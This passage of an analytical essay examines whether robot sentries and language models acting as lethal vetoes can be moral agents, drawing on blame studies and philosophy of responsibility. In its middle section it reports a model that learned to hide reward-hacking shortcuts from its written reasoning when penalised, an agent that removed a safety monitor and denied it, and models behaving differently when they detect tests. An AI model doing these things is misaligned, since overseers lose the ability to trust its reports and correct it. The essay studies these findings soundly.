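A sentry that met all these conditions could consider whether an order was right, explain its answer and act on it, so it could also refuse. This is the unpredictability that worried Bellaby, who adds that the machine would have no natural loyalty. Most people would defend their own town first, but a machine that valued all lives equally would have no such preference. It might conclude that killing its owners would lead to the fewest deaths, or that hunger or disease was a greater threat than the enemy.

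Armies already rely on guards who can refuse orders, and the law requires them to refuse some. Refusing to shoot prisoners would make a robot sentry a better weapon, at least for an army that meant to obey the law. Bellaby's objection is therefore strongest when nobody can predict which orders the machine will refuse. Officers can partly predict what their soldiers will refuse to do, because they grew up among similar people. They would have to test a machine to find this out, and one free to rewrite its principles might change after the tests.

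Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, see a problem whether or not artificial agents are conscious. Robots may lack capacities that moral decisions require, such as empathy. If they become intelligent enough to ease that worry, they might have moral standing, and people will have to ask whether it is permissible to create them to do human bidding. Zárdai applies a similar dilemma to war. A machine without human-like capacities cannot make moral judgements or be responsible for them, so it should not choose whom to kill. Creating a machine with those capacities only to kill and be killed is cruel, and even a conscript was not born for that purpose. Sparrow adds that armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but losing a machine that was a full moral person would matter as much as losing a soldier.

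One solution would be to build a moral agent that cannot suffer. The Gradient's essay proposes such robots, which armies would have little or no duty to protect. Semler also leaves open the possibility of moral agents to whom nobody owes anything for their own sake, but warns in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) that they would not be interchangeable with human beings, because some decisions call for relationships or forms of responsibility that depend on having feelings. If being answerable for a death includes being able to grieve over it, a robot that cannot suffer would be the wrong one to make the decision, even if it could judge correctly.

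Even a machine without feelings might be owed something. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. On that view, an army could wrong a self-governing sentry by forcing it to serve, though it would never feel distress. The ordinary sentry raises no such problem because it cannot govern itself. But people may not be able to tell whether more advanced machines have moral standing. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) argues that they would then have to either treat the machines as persons and risk sacrificing human interests for things that have none, or refuse and risk doing them grave wrongs. For example, an officer would have to decide whether to send a soldier under enemy fire to retrieve a damaged sentry.

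## Do people treat a lethal machine as a moral agent, and would that make it one?

On most philosophical accounts of responsibility, it makes no sense to blame the sentry. In experiments, though, many ordinary people blame machines for deaths, while others will not judge a machine at all. Psychologists have measured whether people will judge the machine, how much they blame it, whether they think its act was wrong, and whether they think it should have been allowed to decide. The results often differ from one measure to another.

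### Judging a drone that launches a strike

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three survey studies about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike risks a child's life, and cancelling it risks a terrorist attack. Participants read that the decision fell to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence. Of those asked about the AI, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with 51% of those asked about the drone.

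The participants who did judge the machines held them to the same norms as the pilot but blamed them differently. As *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises the result, the pilot received far more blame for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the artificial agents received similar blame either way. Malle's team suggests that people see a pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify his actions, and less readily see a machine this way. If so, people might excuse the human guard because he had orders, but not the sentry, which can only follow its program.

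In a 2015 study by Malle and others, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine could divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. Diverting the train seemed wrong to 49% of participants when the human did it, but to only 13% when the robot did. Doing nothing seemed wrong to 15% when the human chose it and to 30% when the robot did. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports a similar asymmetry in blame. Small changes to a story can remove such differences.

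Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, then gave 199 people a version in which hitting the lone miner slowed the train, so his death was no longer a side effect. The asymmetry disappeared. About 36% thought diverting the train was wrong and 16% thought doing nothing was wrong, with no reliable difference between human and robot. Average blame, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing. The new version also emphasized the lives saved more, so it is unclear which change removed the asymmetry.

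### Should the machine be allowed to decide?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray mainly asked who should make the decision. In one of their nine studies, 242 people from the United States and Canada read about a drone over Baghdad that detects a man matching a terrorist's description. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet, an autonomous computer system, decides to fire. The missile misses the man and kills four children. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave a rating of 2.97 to the colonel making such a decision and 1.69 to CompNet making it.

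The story had described the colonel as compassionate and CompNet as totally lacking in compassion, which could have biased the answers. But the gap was nearly as large (2.77 against 1.65) when Bigman and Gray left those descriptions out. In another study, with 485 people, some read that the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. This good outcome raised the ratings, but people still preferred the colonel by a wide margin.

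These participants seem to react somewhat like Purves and colleagues, who object to a machine's attack even when it hits the right person. But one lucky strike isn't evidence that a machine is reliable. Bigman and Gray tested whether reliability matters to people, using the case of a risky operation on a child. When a computer and a doctor both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of people chose the computer to decide. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Yet when separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, a better success rate made no significant difference. People may give the machine credit only when they can compare the two records.

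Participants also rated how much of a mind each decision-maker had. In the larger drone study, CompNet scored 2.50 out of 5 for abilities such as thinking and planning, but only 1.10 for the capacity to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the aversion, which suggests that people objected to CompNet because they did not regard it as a full moral agent. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because in a further medical study, giving the computer an emotional voice made people think it felt more but did not significantly increase their acceptance of it.

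*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* found no difference in how permissible or wrong participants judged the human's and the AI's actions, though they rated the AI as less moral than the human (53.1 versus 61.7). This may not contradict Bigman and Gray, because people can accept an act while objecting to who chose it.

More recent work shows that the aversion is widespread but not absolute. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, the least popular use was one close to the sentry, a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of a seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). CompNet did much worse,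 but Bigman and Gray's participants had read about civilians in the line of fire, and the survey question didn't mention any.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that believing AI benefits society predicted people's answers about this system much more strongly than moral opposition to lethal autonomy did (standardised coefficients of 0.74 and −0.17). Many people apparently judged the weapon by their opinion of AI in general.

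*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports a result that goes against the general aversion. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people facing a real moral decision handed it over more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. The decision was their own, unlike the colonel's, and that may have changed what they wanted from a machine. But people can delegate a choice to a machine without thinking of the machine as a moral agent. Some might prefer a machine because nobody else then has to carry the burden of the decision.

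### Blame for a war crime

Sparrow thought people would typically be reluctant to hold a robot morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using a version of his story about a military aircraft. General Smith sends the aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either a man called Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

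Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, with the largest gap in Germany. EMEX2's average rating for moral responsibility was still significantly above the middle of the seven-point scale overall, although in Japan it was not clearly different from the middle. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent Woods, and the average responsibility for general and pilot together was nearly the same in both versions.

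Participants answered a question about causal responsibility before the moral one, so they probably were not just saying that EMEX2 caused the deaths. But they had read that EMEX2 made its own decisions, and they had no way to reject the question separately from the rating scales. Some who gave EMEX2 a middling score might have declined to judge it if they had been in Malle's study.

People can also assign blame according to who chose the method. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack banks. People blamed the AI more than the user. When the experimenters swapped the roles, people blamed the human hacker more than the AI that had given the instruction. Applying the same rule to humans and machines is closer to treating the machine as an agent than giving it a middling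 score on a scale. However, the story involved no deaths, and its AI chose a method nobody had suggested, whereas the sentry only carries out the method its makers gave it.

### Could enough blame make the sentry responsible?

Suppose nearly everyone came to blame robot sentries for the people they shot. On one reading of Strawson, to be responsible is to be a fit target for practices such as resentment and blame, and there is no deeper fact for the public to get wrong. Whether the sentries would be responsible then depends on what makes something a fit target.

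If a fit target for blame is simply whatever a community blames, enough blame would make the sentry responsible, just as enough acceptance turns printed paper into money. Another view is that a fit target is one it makes sense to blame, which means a whole community can be mistaken. People's habits support this second view, since those who learn that an injury was an accident usually drop their resentment and think it was misplaced from the start. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's approach in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), held that it is fair to blame only those who can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour by them. The sentry would fail that test however many people blamed it.

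Strawson's ideas can therefore support either side. *Asymmetric Communication* treats agency as a status that people grant, but it also cites a recent argument, based on Strawson's reactive attitudes, that language models cannot be accountable.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives appearance a larger role. In *Moral Appearances* (2010), he pointed out that we treat other people as moral agents based on how they look and behave, without demanding proof of their mental states. He argued that we might come to treat robots the same way if they appeared enough like us. He had earlier proposed speaking of "virtual" moral agency and responsibility, which people ascribe to artificial agents based on their appearance.

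This has experimental support as a description of what people do. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* reports a University of Helsinki study in which people read about a robot or a human facing a dilemma like the runaway train. They judged the same decision less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did.

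Appearance is a much weaker argument that such robots *are* moral agents. It is a fairly good guide to other people because they share our biology and we have years of experience of how remorse, for instance, affects what someone does next. A robot's designers choose its appearance, so if appearance were enough, they could decide whether the sentry was responsible by adding or removing an anguished face. Manufacturers would have a motive to add one, since, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Coeckelbergh himself did not conclude that such robots are moral agents. In a 2020 article on AI and explainability, he assumed that only humans can be responsible agents.

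People also blame things that nobody thinks are agents. Herodotus says the Persian king Xerxes had the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridges across it. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many thought the large triangle was a bully. People have often made the opposite mistake and denied full moral agency to other human beings. So the fact that about half of Malle's participants judged a drone and the other half refused doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent.

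### When would blame be evidence of agency?

Even if blame cannot make a machine a moral agent, it could be a sign that the machine already is one. Whether it is depends on how often people blame machines that are not agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people would blame a machine that was a moral agent and 60% would blame one that was not. Learning that someone blames a machine would then multiply the odds that it is an agent by only 1.33 (0.8 divided by 0.6). Asking thousands more people would add little if they were all making the same mistake.

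Kneer and Christen suggest that people may wrongly credit the machine with malice or recklessness, or may talk as if it had intentions without really believing it does. They also suggest that people may want to punish somebody and settle for whatever is available, as the philosopher John Danaher fears.

Blame would be good evidence that a machine is a moral agent only if it depended on the abilities that matter for agency. Experimenters could tell some participants that a sentry only matches clothing, and tell others that it can recognise a surrender, explain why prisoners should be spared and refuse an order to shoot them. If blame were good evidence, the second group would blame the sentry much more for shooting a prisoner. Giving the sentry a face or a friendly name would make little difference, as would participants' general enthusiasm for AI. Participants would also keep blaming the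 sentry after an engineer explained how it works.

The blame should not depend on who else is available to take it, either. Listing a machine among the candidates may itself encourage people to give it a share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) helps to check for this by having mock jurors divide the fault for a harm with the AI on the list and again with the AI removed.

Even if blame passed all these tests, researchers could not measure how reliably people detect agency in machines, because they have no machines that they already know to be agents. They could check people's judgement on human cases instead, since most people adjust their blame sensibly for toddlers, sleepwalkers and victims of threats. But good judgement about humans would extend to machines only if cues such as hesitation or an apology meant the same thing in a machine that engineers could have built to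 produce them.

The sentry's design already settles whether it is a moral agent, so a poll showing that people blamed it would be evidence only about the people. Public reactions could be more informative about a machine that its own makers did not fully understand.

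## Do language models that reason about ethics change the answer?

A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, though they do not fully understand the model they have built. The sentry has only a score for the jacket of the man who limps towards the border with his walking stick above his head. Given a description of the same man, a good language model can write that the stick is probably not a weapon, that he seems to be surrendering, and that shooting him would be wrong.

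Suppose engineers connect such a model to the sentry. When the classifier's score passes the threshold, the gun waits while the model examines the camera's pictures, writes out the considerations for and against firing, and ends with "fire" or "hold fire". This machine makes moral decisions, as it appears to, only if the model picks out the considerations that matter and those considerations determine its verdict.

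### Acceptable answers and relevant reasons

Most tests of ethics in language models check only whether the answers are acceptable. Julia Haas and colleagues object to this in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that they distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons). They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

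For example, people have written many passages condemning the shooting of prisoners, so a model could learn to object whenever a description mentions raised hands. A tester could expose this with a case that only looks like surrender, such as a spotter who raises both arms to signal to a mortar crew. A model that treated him as a prisoner would have learned to recognize the gesture without learning why it matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Haas and colleagues also stress that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Deep mud, for instance, may explain why a man is slow to drop his rifle.

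*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Where a moral rule conflicted with the greater benefit, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. In later experiments, most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so the same dilemma could produce opposite advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more natural, everyday cases.

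Those three models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may not share the fault. The method is still useful because it uses verdicts to learn about reasons. Whether a question asks about acting or refraining is not a moral consideration. If rewording the question reverses the verdict, something other than the moral facts helped produce that verdict, however sensible the accompanying argument sounds.

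Xu, Zhu and Yan also studied verdicts in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*. Over 50,400 trials, they presented nine models with four kinds of dilemma involving people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex, and found significant biases. Such biases would be dangerous in a machine that chooses targets by their appearance.

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how models reason about moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios should include or avoid. A model earns credit for noticing a consideration or weighing a trade-off, and several different conclusions can be defensible. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores, so an army could not infer from such results that a model was fit to judge a surrender.

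Test scenarios often point out the features that matter, which makes the task easier than it is at a border. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assessed six models on five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. When the experimenters buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than those people. The guard's work resembles the harder test, because nobody tells him that the empty right hand of the figure in the fog is what matters.

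*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes structural conditions that a morally competent system should meet whatever its values, rather than using human experts as the standard. It argues that agents built on language models don't meet them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests one such condition, transitivity. A model that puts sparing civilians above obeying orders, and obeying orders above saving ammunition, should also put sparing civilians above saving ammunition, because otherwise no single ranking explains its choices.

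Consistency is weak evidence of moral competence, however, because the sentry applies its one rule with perfect consistency and has no moral competence. Inconsistency doesn't prove a lack of it either, because a good person may have no fixed ranking of duties. Ross thought that which duty matters more depends on the situation.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can credit a model with moral reasoning without evaluating the chain of reasoning itself. That evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, because the grader assesses only a text, which may be excellent and yet have had little effect on the model's verdict.

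### Did the written reasons produce the answer?

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Reasons written before a verdict can therefore influence it. But each step also involves a huge number of calculations that don't appear in the text. These may determine the verdict before the model writes any reasons, or base it on grounds that the written reasons don't mention.

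Miles Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They showed models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and defended it with arguments about the subject matter that rarely mentioned the pattern. On questions involving social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds. A model attached to the sentry might veto fewer shots at dark-skinned men while every explanation in its log mentioned only posture and distance.

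Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answers changed. An answer that stayed the same did not depend on the altered reasoning. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

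People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. If this gap between stated and real reasons doesn't show that people never act for reasons, a similar gap can't by itself show that machines never do.

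But training can widen the gap in a model. Developers reward models for scoring well on tasks, and a model sometimes earns the score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and produced no released model.

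| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the suspicious features, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the silent ones increased from 112 to about 459.

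Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that scored the model could not see its reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison as reported does not establish that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, but it does show that a model can stop mentioning a practice without giving it up. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

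An army could make the same mistake with the sentry. Suppose its trainers marked the model down whenever it wrote "I cannot see his hands, but the score is high" and allowed the shot. The model might learn to hold fire in such cases, or it might learn to allow the shot and leave out the sentence about the hands.

Models can give false accounts of what they did as well as why they did it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Investigators can check such a denial against computer records, but a model's explanation of why it let a shot go ahead is much harder to check because ordinary records do not include its reasons.

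### What would show that a model acts for a reason?

Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an act, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. A guard may know that a man is attacking, which would justify shooting him, but shoot because the man insulted him the day before. If the guard later cites the attack, he justifies the shooting but misstates why he did it. A model's written reasoning is open to the same doubt. It is evidence that the model can produce a relevant consideration, but something else may have determined the verdict.

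If Markovits is right, acting for a reason does not require putting the reason into words. A model that held fire because a man was surrendering, but wrote nothing about it, might have a better claim to have acted for that reason than one that wrote a paragraph about surrender but would have reached the same verdict whether or not he was surrendering.

Experimenters can look for the reasons behind a model's verdict by changing one fact at a time. They could show the model the same scene with a man's hands up and then down, or with him holding a rifle and then a crutch. They could also make changes that ought not to matter, such as rewording the question or altering the colour of his skin. If the verdict changed with the rifle but not with his skin colour, they would have evidence about the model's reasons that did not depend on the model's own explanation.

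The scenes would have to be new to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which can lead to unintended behaviour in situations unlike those it trained on. Haas's facsimile problem is much the same worry. A model with the intended reasons and one with unintended reasons give identical answers until a case separates them, such as the spotter with his arms in the air.

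Unlike the lock that opens only for the right key, a model that passed these tests would respond to many moral considerations in combination, including some its makers had not foreseen. Purves and colleagues could still object that the model has no mental states and so cannot act for reasons. Philosophers who understand beliefs largely in terms of what they lead an agent to do would be inclined to say the model has some, while those who think mental states require consciousness would not. Better experiments cannot settle that dispute, but they can rule out many machines that only seem to respond to reasons. On the evidence so far, models can produce relevant moral considerations, but they respond to them unevenly and do not reliably report what influenced their answers.

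### Rules and judgement in developers' documents

Companies that build language models must decide how much judgement their models should exercise. OpenAI sets out its choice in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company explained in March 2026 that the document contains hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance. For example, a model about to take an action with side effects should favour reversible steps and keep its actions proportionate to the goal.

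OpenAI considered whether a sufficiently intelligent model could work from a goal such as "be helpful and safe" instead of detailed rules. It answered that intelligence can often replace such rules in mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make in ethics. Similarly, a more intelligent classifier could not supply *r*, the sentry's weighting of civilian deaths against missed soldiers. OpenAI also doubted that explicit rules could ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour, which comes close to denying codifiability.

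The October 2026 version relies more on judgement. It groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement in situations that a model's instructions do not address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

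Those two demands can conflict. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model is least useful in unanticipated cases if it follows instructions only literally, but puts its own judgement in place of people's if it "privately decides" what they really want. In the Spec's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

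Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples do not show a model what to do in hard cases. If McDowell is right, this is a serious gap, because he expected written codes to go wrong in hard cases. Mowshowitz also observes that the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach is closer to McDowell's picture of moral education, though a document that describes good character does not guarantee that training will produce it.

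In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control first. The 37-page document will guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters in an interview that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

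*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Google's training run suggests that the ban on hidden reasoning will be hard to enforce. Penalising suspicious passages in a model's reasoning could teach the model to leave them out.

Both companies were writing about general-purpose models, not weapons. Their guidance is harder to apply to the sentry than to the angry email. The user who wrote the email can hear the model's doubts and decide for himself, but no officer is present when an enemy soldier approaches the sentry at night. The model must either veto the shot, which puts its own judgement in place of the order, or allow it, in which case its doubts make no difference to the soldier. Engineers could have it hold fire and call an officer, but then a person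 would make the decision in every doubtful case.

### A model that writes the profile or vetoes the shot

Little changes if the model only writes the target profile. It might write a better description than an engineer would, warn that hunters wear surplus jackets, and refuse to include an ethnic group's traditional dress. But it finishes its work before anyone appears at the border, so Lieblich's complaint that programmers exercise their discretion too early also applies to the model. Refusing to include the traditional dress is a better candidate for a moral decision than any shot the sentry fires afterwards, but it is a decision about a rule, not about whether to shoot a particular person.

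A veto makes more difference, because the model looks at the particular person before the gun fires.

| Earlier objection to the sentry | Effect of a veto |
|---|---|
| Clothing does not show surrender, wounds or a medic's role | Weaker, if the model notices them |
| Nobody can write down all of morality as rules | Weaker, because the model learned from examples |
| The program settles every case in advance | Weaker, because the model can respond to facts that nobody listed |
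| The machine cannot spare a lawful target | Weaker, if its instructions leave it free to |
| It cannot act for the reasons that justify killing | Unsettled |
| It does not grasp what a human life is worth | Stands, if grasping this takes feelings or a life of one's own |
| Nobody can meaningfully punish it | Stands, if punishment requires suffering |

The model might hold fire on Orwell's soldier and write that he is a fellow creature, since Orwell's essay is probably among the texts it learned from. A soldier chasing his hat would be a better test, because the model is less likely to have read about that case.

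The right-reasons objection applies to a model's veto only when the model lets a shot go ahead, because Purves and colleagues require the right reasons only for killing people. A man spared for a silly reason has no complaint. If the model allows the shot, the machine has killed him, and the objection is as strong as the case for denying that the model acts for reasons.

A veto could save lives whether or not that question has an answer. In the village, the sentry flagged 95 soldiers and 100 civilians. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model stops 90% of the shots at civilians and 10% of the shots at soldiers. The sentry would then kill, on average, 10 civilians and 85.5 soldiers, so more than a tenth of the people it killed would still be civilians. Leaving it switched on would be justified for any *r* below 8.55, compared with 0.95 without the veto.

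The benefit shrinks if the model makes the same errors as the classifier. Both might mistake a hunter's military surplus jacket for a uniform, especially if the model received the classifier's label along with the picture. If the model stopped only half of the shots at civilians, 50 civilians would die, and *r* would have to be below 1.71. To get an independent check, engineers would have to withhold the label from the model and test both programs on the same difficult cases.

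The wording of the question could also affect whether the sentry shoots someone. A model with the bias toward answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found would tend to spare people if engineers asked it "Should the sentry fire?" but would tend to allow the shot if they asked "Should the sentry stop this shot?" The effect of omission bias is also unclear, because the model might treat either firing or interfering with the gun as the action to avoid. An army would have to test several wordings on whichever model it used.

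Relying on the model's veto would also require the model to behave at the border as it had in the tests. The Model Spec includes a rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Engineers could hardly test a veto on real prisoners, so they would depend on something like this rule. A model that recognised a simulation might spare all the simulated prisoners but behave differently with real ones.

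If the sentry killed a man who was surrendering, his family could ask the model why it had allowed the shot. Unlike the sentry alone, the model could generate a detailed reply, respond to their objections and perhaps acknowledge an error. This is much closer to being answerable than a log with a score of 0.93. But neither the family nor a court could assume that the reply described what had produced the verdict. Investigators would learn more by rerunning the scene with one fact changed at a time, and by finding out who had chosen the model and worded its question.

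## If the robot does not decide, who does?

Nobody can sensibly blame the robot sentry for shooting a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. But people made the choices that led to the shot, some of them years before he reached the border. How responsible each person is depends on what they could foresee and what they could have done about it.

### The people behind one shot

| Person | What they chose | What they could foresee | What was out of their hands |
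|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of the target profile | To make clothing the only trigger | That soldiers surrender in uniform | Where the army would put the weapon |
| People who labelled the images | Which pictures count as "enemy uniform" | Little, unless someone told them what the labels were for | Everything that happened afterwards |
| Whoever set the threshold | How to trade one kind of error against the other | The error rates in the test images | Who would walk in front of the gun |
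| Officials who approved the weapon | To accept it, with or without restrictions | Any fault visible in the design or the trials | Whether commanders would keep to the restrictions |
| Commander who chose the place | To put it on this border for months | Who lives nearby, and that enemy soldiers might give up | The design |
| Officer who switched it on | To activate it and leave it running | Whatever training and recent reports had taught | The design and, usually, the place |

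The contract workers who labelled photographs of jackets have the best excuse, since they may never have learned that their labels would be used to aim a gun. The designer has hardly any excuse, because anyone could realise that a man who surrenders still has his jacket on and so still looks like a target. Whoever set the threshold for identifying a target decided how many civilians to put at risk for each soldier stopped.

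The officials had a legal duty to look for faults like these. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The officials could have rejected the sentry or sent it back to have a surrender detector added.

None of these people knew that this man would surrender on this day, but that does not excuse them. A driver who speeds past a school as children are leaving is not excused by not knowing which child will step into the road. Anyone who understood that the sentry detects only clothing and would stand on a wartime border for months could foresee that it would eventually shoot someone who was surrendering.

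A harder problem is that the people who understood the machine were often not the ones who could stop it. The designer knew that raising one's hands would not stop the gun from firing but did not choose where to deploy it, and the officer who could switch it off may never have learned this, so each can blame somebody else. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. It arises whenever large organisations do harm. Part of the remedy is to make people pass on what they know. If the designer tells the army plainly that the sentry cannot recognise surrender, the officer has a reason to switch it off and no excuse for leaving it on.

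In a similar case in 2003, soldiers made the final decision to fire, but they relied on a target profile that other people had written. An American Patriot air-defence battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from around the world and not just the threat expected from Iraq. The board also pointed to the battery's training, the rules of engagement and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly.

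### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

The sentry's victims have too many people to blame, if anything. Some philosophers fear that more advanced machines would leave nobody.

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because the maker or operator can predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up these machines, so people would have to live with harms that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover.

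The sentry's behaviour is fixed, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it. It might apply to a version that retrained its classifier every night on the day's images. Even then, unpredictability alone would not excuse anyone. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot predict whom it will maul, and we blame him partly because he can't. There is a responsibility gap only if people could not have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

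Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He argued that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians. He thought we owe this even to enemies, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and because their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement also has a practical purpose, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. Sparrow allowed for isolated accidents, so a weapon fails his condition only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. He thought anti-personnel mines fail it, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who steps on them.

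He then asked who would answer for the intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and ruled out the candidates one by one.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever sent it into battle anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

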